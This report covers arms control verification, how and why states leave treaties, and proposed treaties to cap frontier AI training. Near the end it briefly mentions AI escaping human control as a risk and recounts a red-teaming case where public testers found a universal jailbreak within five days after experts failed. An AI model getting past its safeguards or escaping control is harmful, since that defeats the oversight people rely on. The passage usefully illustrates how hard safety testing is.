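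The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump wanted a new agreement that included China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, refused to take part. IBC World News' *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, as calling a treaty with only one other nuclear power inappropriate. The News International's *Russia says ready to talk to US on nuclear limits* reports analysts' concern that, without a replacement, each side would plan for the worst and have reason to build more weapons.

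Nothing has replaced New START. The day after it expired, the Kremlin said Russia and the United States both saw a need to start talks quickly, but six months later the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no such dialogue. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and issued a statement promising "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). They set no limits on weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they also gave no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, and that Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply.

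| | Gain from breach | How others detected it | Response | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (Soviet Union) | A secret weapon that its main rival had given up | An outbreak, then a defector | Private pressure, no formal penalty | Breach from the start |
| NPT (North Korea) | Protection against attack or overthrow | Inspectors, within months | Aid in return for a shutdown, later sanctions | Member for 17 years, plutonium shutdown for 8 |
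| INF (Russia) | Missiles that could reach most of Europe | American intelligence | Accusation, then American withdrawal | About 20 years before the alleged tests |
| New START (Russia and the United States) | Small, since both already had large arsenals | Inspections until 2020, then mainly satellites and other intelligence | Each side withheld data | 15 years in force, the last three with Russia's participation suspended |

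### Iran and the inspectors

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined the attack later that month. Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the strikes, but afterward Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with them. It signed a new arrangement for inspections in September but declared it void in November, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. A second American and Israeli war against Iran began in February 2026.

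International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but have had no access to the bombed sites since the 2025 strikes. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency could not locate about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which is close to bomb grade. Iran has also never let inspectors into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency cannot rule out that some of the material has gone to a weapons programme, though none of this proves that Iran is making a bomb.

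Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their attacks. When Washington offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the money might tempt inspectors to spy, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, promised to protect confidential information. Iran may also have material to hide, so its complaints should not be taken entirely at face value. But Iran has been attacked twice and has good reason to fear what inspectors might reveal. Coe and Vaynman used the same reasoning to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of civilian plants but not of military bases.

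In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That month Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported. On 23 November the chairman of parliament's national security commission said it would urgently pass such a bill once the country's leadership decided to leave, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. At the end of November the leadership had announced no decision, and Iran was still formally a member but was blocking most of the checks on its compliance.

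### How far verification prolonged compliance

Verification helped most in the INF Treaty by making possible an agreement that neither side would otherwise have trusted. Inspectors watched both sides destroy missiles that would have taken years to replace. Russia's alleged cruise missile tests began seven years after the inspections ended, but the lack of inspections may not explain them. The permanent inspectors in Russia had watched a factory for ballistic missiles and might well have missed a cruise missile made elsewhere. Russia's interests had also changed, as several of its neighbours were acquiring missiles that the treaty barred it from having.

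North Korea's reactor shutdown is better evidence that verification can prolong restraint. Inspectors could confirm that the reactor was idle, so the United States could keep sending fuel without trusting North Korea. The inspectors could do nothing about uranium work elsewhere, and when the exchange broke down, North Korea expelled them, which mainly signaled to the world that the restraint was over.

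The United States and Russia stayed at or near New START's limits for almost six years without on-site inspections. Satellites may have been enough to deter large violations, or neither country may have wanted many more warheads. The lack of inspections still made small breaches harder to judge and left each government less able to reassure its own sceptics.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a large treaty violation can last a long time when nobody has the right to inspect. Inspections might not have prevented it, since a government willing to disguise weapons work as civilian research would have tried to deceive inspectors too.

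These are mostly cases of failure, so they cannot show how often arms control works. They do show that detecting a violation achieves little when nobody is able or willing to punish the violator. The United States responded to Russia's missile by ending the treaty, which also released Russia from its obligations. Early warning still helps the other side prepare, but by then the treaty is no longer restraining the state that broke it.

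## How states leave treaties, and what leaving costs

The United States left the INF Treaty lawfully in 2019, by giving six months' notice under a clause both sides had accepted in 1987. A state that leaves this way has no further duties under the treaty once the notice runs out, but remains responsible for earlier violations, as Helfer (2010) explains in *Exiting Custom*. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and crimes against humanity, has a similar rule. President Rodrigo Duterte took the Philippines out of the ICC in 2019, after the court began examining killings in his campaign against drugs. The court kept jurisdiction over killings committed before the withdrawal, and Philippine police arrested Duterte on its warrant in March 2025.

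### Exit clauses and notice periods

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, found that exit clauses vary widely, though lawyers had tended to dismiss them as boilerplate. The simplest clause lets a state leave whenever it likes, usually after a period of notice and without giving reasons. Others rule out exit for the first few years or allow it only at intervals. Many conventions of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, allow exit during only one year in every ten, and a state that misses its chance is bound for another ten years. Some treaties offer only one opportunity to leave, and some automatically stop binding a state when it joins a replacement treaty.

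| Treaty | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | The state must describe the extraordinary events that endanger its supreme interests |
| World Trade Organization agreement | 6 months | None |
| European Convention on Human Rights | 6 months | No exit in a state's first five years |
| Landmine convention | 6 months | The state must explain its reasons, and stays bound during an armed conflict |
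| International Criminal Court | 1 year | None |
| North Atlantic Treaty (NATO) | 1 year | No exit in the treaty's first twenty years, which ended in 1969 |
| Treaty on European Union | 2 years, unless both sides agree on an earlier or later date | The state must follow its own constitution |

Arms control treaties often require "extraordinary events" for withdrawal, but Helfer notes that the departing state decides for itself whether such events have happened. The government must give a public reason, but no one has the power to reject it. Rules on war are stricter. Under the Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners and the wounded, a state that gives notice of withdrawal during a conflict stays bound until peace returns, because a state would most like to be free of the rules while it is at war.

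A government does not need to withdraw from a fixed-term treaty if it is willing to wait for the treaty to end, as Russia and the United States did with New START. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty without an exit clause is presumed not to allow withdrawal, but some states have left such treaties anyway. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950. They all returned within a few years and accepted the fiction that they had only paused their participation. Some paid part of the dues they had missed.

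### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left such a treaty about once every ten days. Only 3.5 per cent of the multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had ever lost a member this way, and exits did not become more common relative to ratifications. Many exits were routine, such as a foreign ministry withdrawing from obsolete agreements or a state replacing an old labour convention with its successor.

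Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, counted only cases in which one state left a treaty while the others remained bound. He found 572 of these from 1945 to 2010, or one for every 130 ratifications in his data.

Departures from international organisations are also rare. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, three or four a year, with no upward trend. According to Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*, their definition excludes arms treaties without a permanent headquarters and agreements such as the Paris climate accord, so the count omits some prominent cases.

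These low numbers do not show that treaties bind their members. A government may stay because leaving would harm its interests, or because the treaty requires so little that leaving is not worth the trouble. Even governments that torture prisoners rarely leave the Convention against Torture.

### Who leaves, and who comes back

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, describe exit as a bargaining tactic that governments use when argument and voting have failed. The states most likely to leave are those whose policy preferences have moved away from the other members', and those that are losing power and expect to have less influence later. They did not find that nationalist governments were consistently more likely to leave, although Choi (2022) concluded from similar evidence that nationalism does matter. States were also no more likely to leave organisations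 with strong enforcement. This is encouraging for anyone designing a treaty with penalties, but states that dislike penalties may simply not join such organisations.

*Democratization and International Organizations* also examined exits between 1965 and 2000. A country one standard deviation more autocratic than average left about 25 per cent more organisations, and no other factor in the analysis was strongly linked to leaving. This is a problem for the lock-in argument, because the autocratic successor a new democracy fears is also the kind of government most likely to leave, as the West African juntas did. The result does not show why autocracies leave, and some may do so because an organisation has criticised or suspended them.

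By one count that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite, governments do not follow through on about 90 per cent of their threats to leave. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, complaining that the rules made it deliver Chinese parcels too cheaply. The other members agreed to change the rates, and the United States cancelled its notice before the waiting period ended. The 90 per cent figure does not show how many other threats won concessions, and some were probably meant only for voters at home. *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organisations, found that when exit threats led to institutional change, the change often made the organisation stronger.

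About half of the states that leave an organisation later return to it. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1980s, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. It is due to leave a third time on 31 December 2026. Other governments can place little reliance on a commitment that changes with the party in power, even if the country is a member most of the time.

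One exit does not usually lead to others, but the departure of a powerful state can. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries left over the next five years. They may have been following Britain or may have had the same complaints. Organisations generally survive losing a member, although von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* that departures by founding members can hasten an organisation's end.

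### Why negotiators leave a way out

Treaty commitments are less reliable when states can leave easily. Helfer points out that easy exit invites governments to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and that it also affects those that stay. For example, a country will hesitate to build a power line to its neighbour if the neighbour can abandon their electricity treaty next year.

States that know they can leave are more willing to join, and may accept deeper commitments when they do. Exit clauses are more common in organisations that decide by majority vote than in those that require unanimity, probably because a member that can be outvoted wants some protection. Koremenos and Nau (2010) argue in *Exit, No Exit* that states fit the terms of exit to the problem a treaty is meant to solve. If exit is too hard, some states will refuse to join, and others will join and then break the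 rules when circumstances change.

An escape clause, a milder kind of flexibility, lets a member temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the treaty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that such clauses help agreements last when governments cannot predict the domestic pressure they will face, provided that a government must give something up to use them.

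Suppose Corvia has promised Doran not to tax imported shoes. Corvia values the future benefits of their treaty at 9. In an ordinary year, its government would gain 3 by imposing the tax. One year in ten, a crisis in the shoe industry raises this gain to 12. The treaty ends if Corvia breaks it.

Without an escape clause, Corvia keeps its promise in ordinary years, when the tariff would gain it 3 but lose it a treaty worth 9, and breaks it in the first crisis, when the tariff gains it 12. Now suppose the treaty lets Corvia impose the tariff for one year if it pays Doran 5 in compensation. In a crisis, Corvia does better by using this clause than by breaking the treaty, because it gains 12, pays 5 and keeps a treaty worth at least 9. In ordinary years, it doesn't impose the tariff, because it would pay 5 to gain 3.

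| Compensation | Ordinary year | Crisis year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escape clause | Keeps its promise | Breaks the treaty | Treaty lasts about ten years on average |
| 2 | Uses the clause | Uses the clause | Treaty survives, but the tariff is almost permanent |
| 5 | Keeps its promise | Uses the clause | Treaty survives and trade is usually free |
| 15 | Keeps its promise | Breaks the treaty | Same as having no clause |

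The numbers are invented, and real negotiators would have to guess them. The arrangement also depends on Corvia being able to undo what it did in the crisis. It can lift a tariff after a year, but a state that used a similar clause to test a new weapon would keep what it had learned.

Compensation of 5 might not deter a much larger country. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* suggests special exit penalties for powerful members, in exchange for privileges such as extra veto rights. But those members would have to agree to the penalties, and then pay them after leaving.

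### What leaving costs on average

Schmidt studied 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, comparing how often the treaty's other members and non-members ratified agreements with that state before and after it left. Over the seven years after the exit, the other members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the departing state than they otherwise would have. Non-members showed no similar reaction, although they also knew about the exit.

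This suggests that leaving damages particular relationships more than a state's general reputation. The effect was larger for exits that attracted more attention, and it spread to other subjects only when the state had left a security or economic treaty. However, a quarrel could cause both the exit and the later drop in cooperation, and comparing members with non-members does not rule that out. Schmidt (2024) argues in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* that exit also pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty.

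Other states and investors also seem to notice when a country leaves an organisation. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found that countries that left later received worse political risk ratings and were less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. But the material losses of countries that left economic organisations were small on average.

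Those averages cover only countries that chose to leave, and a government is more likely to leave when it expects to lose little. Orbán's Hungary had a great deal to lose by leaving the European Union and stayed, so the averages don't include it. The countries that left therefore probably lost less, on average, than the remaining members would lose by leaving.

Leaving a treaty may harm a politician even less than it harms the country. The Fletcher Forum's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* reports that 73 per cent of Republicans supported leaving the INF Treaty, while 74 per cent of Democrats opposed leaving. A president who leaves a treaty that his own voters dislike faces little of the domestic pressure that is supposed to prevent withdrawal.

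### Britain and the European Union

Britain's exit from the European Union is the best test of whether making it slow and expensive to leave keeps a country in. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union favours the members that stay. A state that gives notice has two years before it leaves, with or without an agreement on what follows, unless a unanimous vote gives it more time. The departing state takes no part in the other members' discussions of its withdrawal.

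British voters chose to leave the EU in June 2016, by 51.9 to 48.1 per cent. The government gave notice in March 2017, obtained three extensions and took Britain out on 31 January 2020. Most EU rules continued to apply until the end of that year. The delay gave opponents time to organise, and in 2018 the EU's court confirmed that Britain could cancel its notice without the other members' consent. Britain also held two general elections, but the second produced a large parliamentary majority for leaving.

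Using comparisons with similar countries and a survey of British companies, Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Economic Impact of Brexit* that by 2025 the British economy was 6 to 8 per cent smaller than it would have been without Brexit. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, assumes that Brexit will reduce productivity by 4 per cent in the long run. The pandemic and the rise in energy prices make any estimate uncertain, but even the lower figure is large. Schmidt notes that the Leave campaign claimed Britain sent the EU £50 million a day. A 6 per cent loss of output is nearly ten times as much, though lost output is not a payment from the budget.

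These figures are well below the 17 points of German income that Chupilkin and colleagues credited to membership for the countries that joined in 2004. Britain was richer to begin with and kept tariff-free trade in goods through a new agreement. A poorer member that lost tariff-free trade would probably suffer more.

High costs did not stop Britain from leaving the EU, partly because they were disputed before the vote and built up gradually after it. They may have discouraged other members from leaving. No other member has started the Article 50 procedure, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that governments watch what happens to a state that leaves.

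### The International Criminal Court

In April 2025 Orbán announced that Hungary would leave the ICC. He did so while welcoming Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, whom the court wanted to arrest on war crimes charges. Aris (2026), in *Hungary's Magyar to reengage with EU but no blank cheques*, writes that Orbán left so that Netanyahu could visit without risking arrest. But the exit could not make the visit lawful, because Hungary had not yet given notice and would remain a member for a year after it did. Hungary ignored its duty to arrest him. The court's judges ruled that July that Hungary had failed to comply, but it faced no serious penalty.

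Hungary gave formal notice on 2 June 2025, so its exit was due to take effect on 2 June 2026. The day after winning the election in April 2026, Magyar promised to reverse the decision. His party hoped to form a government by early May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hungary's new prime minister suspends state media and recommits to Europe* (2026). That would leave it a few weeks to cancel the notice. To return after 2 June, Hungary would have to rejoin as a new member.

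Earlier cases show that a year's notice can give a new president or an independent court time to stop a withdrawal. In late 2016, Burundi, South Africa and the Gambia all gave notice that they would leave the International Criminal Court. The Gambia's president lost an election soon afterwards, and his successor cancelled the notice. A South African court ruled that the government had needed parliament's approval to give notice, so the government cancelled too. Of the three countries, only Burundi left.

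### The landmine convention

The 1997 landmine convention bans anti-personnel mines, which kill and maim civilians long after a war ends. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. All five had left by 20 February 2026.

The withdrawing states feared an attack by Russia, which never joined the convention. They may have hurried because a state remains bound during an armed conflict, so waiting until an invasion would have been too late. Ukraine was already at war and could not complete a withdrawal, so it announced that it was suspending the convention, although the convention has no provision for suspension.

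These governments faced little more than criticism from campaigners and the United Nations for leaving. Their voters shared their worry about Russia, and Finland's parliament approved the exit by 157 votes to 18. In terms of the binding conditions, the governments had more to gain from leaving than before, nobody would penalise them, and domestic opinion favoured exit.

After joining the convention in 2012, Finland destroyed about a million mines, so when it left it had to start building a new stockpile. When a state destroys equipment under a treaty, the restraint can outlast its membership until it replaces what it destroyed. Mines are cheap and simple to make, so replacing them does not take very long.

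### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. The WHO exit took effect on 22 January 2026 and the Paris exit on 27 January. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country had paid its dues. The United States still owed about $260 million when it left.

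On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies. The number overstates the change because, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out, the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and only a handful of them, including the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, are on the list. Some other bodies on the list, such as the United Nations University, do not have states as members. Trump kept the country in the United Nations, where it has a veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the most votes. This selection fits the idea that the benefits of membership keep states in organisations, and it suggests that they do so most effectively where the member already has the most influence.

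The list includes the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate approved in 1992 and which is the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. Trump had already left the Paris Agreement once, in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined it within four months. Only members of the framework convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so once the United States is out of both, a future president will have to rejoin the convention first.

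Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, reports that American exits leave public support for international cooperation largely intact around the world, and expects no cascade of withdrawals. But governments may act differently from their publics. About two weeks after Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, Argentina's president announced that his country would leave too.

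### Who can decide to leave

The American constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not mention leaving one. In December 1978, President Carter announced that he was ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, and members of Congress sued him. A year later the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power to end the treaty. Presidents have since withdrawn the country from several treaties on their own authority, and most lawyers accept that they can, at least when they follow the treaty's exit clause.

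Those who want Congress to have a say in leaving treaties rely partly on history. When the US Constitution was written, leaving a treaty was much the same as breaking it, and a broken treaty could justify war, which only Congress may declare. This argument is weaker now because most modern treaties allow exit, so leaving one no longer wrongs the other parties in the same way.

Congress has passed laws to restrict the president's power to leave treaties, with little success so far. In 2020 Trump gave notice that the United States was leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over members' territory. He did not give Congress the 120 days' warning that a statute required. A 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. No president has tested this law, and it is unclear who could sue if one did.

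A president can therefore end an American treaty commitment alone, even though making it may have required the votes of 67 senators. Some scholars argue that a later president could rejoin a treaty based on the Senate's original approval. If they are right, a president could rejoin as easily as leave, which would help cooperation recover but would not make the commitment more durable.

Other countries make leaving harder. In 2017 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that the government could not give notice under Article 50 without an act of Parliament. Parliament passed one within weeks, so the ruling did not stop Brexit. A similar ruling in South Africa, however, kept that country in the ICC.

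Leaving a treaty also does not necessarily end its effects at home. Helfer (2019), in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, treats this as unsettled, because a state's own statutes can still impose a duty after international law no longer does. When Britain left the European Union, Parliament kept thousands of EU rules in force as British law, since repealing them all at once would have left gaps in areas from food safety to aviation. Ministers have since removed or rewritten many of them, but much of that law still applies.

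## What a frontier AI agreement would ask of states

No treaty yet limits frontier AI. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which obliges its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories by late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Only the EU had ratified the convention, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May.

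The convention enters into force about three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified but is not a member, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. It therefore cannot take effect before February 2027.

Even in force, the convention would do little about frontier AI. It leaves out national defence, does not require parties to apply it to national security work, and mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use. Each party also decides how to deal with private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly and the EU will rely on its AI Act, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

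The EU's AI Act is binding law for companies, with extra duties for those that provide the most powerful models. But the EU can amend it without other states' consent, so it is not a commitment to them.

Other arrangements create no treaty duties. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, but their arrangement for reporting serious incidents to each other was not yet operating in mid-November. The White House accord, also from September 2026, is a voluntary pledge by technology companies, as are the commitments AI developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

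The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Chatham House, a London research institute, thinks such efforts help show that governments are willing to talk. But it notes that the UN generally cannot override governments on technology, and that talks run by consensus tend to settle on whatever the least willing governments will accept.

### A halt led by the United States and China

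*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a far more demanding agreement, under which states would stop anyone from building a superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task, until it is safe to do so, which could take decades. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, and they fear that one built too early could wipe out humanity. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has similar rules but a different governing body.

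The main limit is on the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. For comparison, the AI Act's extra duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP. The companion draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, so a developer could not escape the ban by improving an older model. People could keep using the models they already had.

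Inspectors would enforce this by watching the chips. States would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 of them could get there in under three hours, so occasional visits would not be enough, and the companion draft provides for continuous on-site monitoring.

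A limit on computation would gradually become less effective if developers kept finding ways to build equally capable models with less of it. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years and 4 × 10²¹ after five, when its developer would no longer have to report it. A single discovery can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved roughly two years' worth of computation.

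The MIRI plan therefore also restricts research. The restrictions in the companion draft cover work on more capable or efficient training methods, better AI chips, and ways of training models across scattered consumer computers. Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked, and states would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this monitoring conceivable. They accept that restricting research is controversial but think a halt would fail without it.

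### Inspections and force

In the MIRI paper, the United States and China form an Executive Council, which can add members later. If a member suspects a hidden site, the council can order an inspection within 24 hours, but only by consensus, so as written, either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The companion draft leaves the decision to a majority of a 15-member council, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Both drafts let the inspected state approve the inspectors. Under the MIRI paper, the United States and China would also use their own intelligence agencies to check compliance.

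A state that broke the rules could face closer monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its AI hardware. As a last resort, members could also take "protective actions" against it, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The state taking action would have to announce what would make it stop, and could not use the action to seize territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a justified action, and the council would review it.

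A member could act only if it had credible evidence that someone was working towards superintelligence or about to start. The companion draft presumes that aim in any unauthorised training above the limits, so crossing a numerical threshold could expose a country to attack. Both drafts justify such action as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training a model is one. Members could also act against states that had never agreed to the treaty.

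### Lighter and shorter agreements

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which development would continue unless auditors found an unacceptable risk. Government AI safety institutes would set a threshold of training computation. Developers that exceeded it would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management, and the institutes would test models during training with access to their inner workings. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure the developer paused development.

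This requires less of states at first, but it depends on tests that Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge are immature. Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Security rules may also prevent institutes from closely examining foreign models. American officials would then mostly test American models, and China would have to trust their judgment about whether an American company needed to pause.

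The treaty's proposed provisions include no penalty for a state that fails to order a pause. They also set no duration or exit terms, so under the Vienna Convention members would presumably have no right to leave. Scholefield and colleagues hope to attract members through trade and a share of AI's benefits. They cite a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

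*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti (of the campaign group ControlAI), Tolga Bilge and others, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years under international oversight. In separate proposals, Miotti and Bilge each suggest letting only one international laboratory build the most powerful models. Bilge's would ban all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The conditional treaty makes no exception for an international laboratory.

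In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a cap on training computation much like MIRI's and focuses on how the cap should end.

| | MIRI's halt | Conditional treaty | Finke's capped term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, no research that advances frontier AI | Audits above a threshold, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | No training above an agreed cap |
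| Who checks | A technical body and national intelligence agencies | Government AI safety institutes | Left open |
| Penalty for a state | Sanctions, loss of chips, force as a last resort | None listed | Mainly a damaged reputation |
| Duration | Unlimited | None stated | Five years, with a possible extension |
| Notice before exit | 12 months | None stated | 4 months |

### Leaving the agreement

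A state could withdraw from MIRI's agreement, but it could not keep its large AI data centres after leaving. Article XV of the companion draft, which covers withdrawal, has the same "extraordinary events" clause as older arms treaties and requires 12 months' notice.

During those 12 months, the departing state would have to help inspectors confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. It would put its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips under approved control outside its territory, or disable them permanently. Other members could still take protective action after it left if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

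Leaving a treaty normally frees a state to do what the treaty forbade. This article would let a state leave but deprive it of the means to resume development. This follows from MIRI's premise that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these exit duties go beyond the precedents they found. They cite the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for continued action against a former member, but concede that the sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

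The departing state would also lose the chips it used to run existing AI systems, including harmless ones. A government that wanted to resume development might therefore keep its chips and break the treaty openly. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Members could also place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

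Finke recommends only four months' notice because he worries that a country outside the agreement could obtain enough chips to catch up with the members and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would need to be free of the agreement within that time to stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, he would not include a withdrawal clause at all. MIRI's long notice period addresses a different danger, protecting the remaining members from the state that leaves.

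### Ending the agreement

Finke examined older agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None listed conditions under which the treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. A ban on biological weapons hardly needs such a rule, since nobody expects them to become safe. But most people who want to limit AI also expect great benefits from it once developers can build it safely, and states would forgo those benefits under a treaty with permanent limits.

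Members also need to believe that the limits will end at the right time. If a government sees no way to lift them, it may refuse to join, or leave when it decides that the danger has passed. If the limits are too easy to lift, a government or company that wants to race ahead can claim that the problem is solved.

Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting the limits. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would need a years-long record of success and broad agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence. States would need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. But the articles on revision and withdrawal do not set a test based on these conditions. Amendments need a consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

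The companion draft has the opposite weakness. Any member can block an amendment, but a majority of council members present and voting can change the training threshold. Ten of the council's 15 members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could raise the threshold. That would leave the ban on superintelligence in place but greatly loosen the rule that gives it practical effect.

Finke rates possible conditions for relaxing the limits by how accurately they track the danger and how easily members could verify them.

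| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race when it arrives |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Someone could cause incidents to prolong the limits |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | A state whose participation is required could refuse |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Nobody has agreed how much is enough |

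Progress on AI safety is hard to measure. In one case, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A government relying on the first result would have thought the system much safer than it was.

Finke therefore wants members to accept limits immediately and settle the conditions for relaxing them later. A new organisation would spend five years working out what developers and governments must achieve to deal with AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Members would then have to agree to its conditions. If they did not, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

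If members disagree, the limits stay in place under MIRI's plan but lapse under Finke's, which requires members to agree to extend them. Under Finke's plan, a state that wants to resume development may therefore only have to refuse the extension. He suggests that a smaller group of members could decide if unanimity looked unlikely. The cap could also weaken before the five years were up, because a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would compound to 243-fold over that period.

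### The case against a treaty

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the United States should not accept treaty limits on its AI development. It leads the world in AI and can expect large economic and military benefits from staying ahead. They think that if it accepted limits, rivals would use the time to catch up or overtake it. They expect governments to cheat when their security is at stake, and they expect that no treaty will ever bind authoritarian governments.

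Scher and colleagues agree that the United States should not stop alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause, so they want China to accept the same limits. A halt that both countries observed would not hand China the lead, though it would prevent the United States from using its greater spending to extend its own lead.

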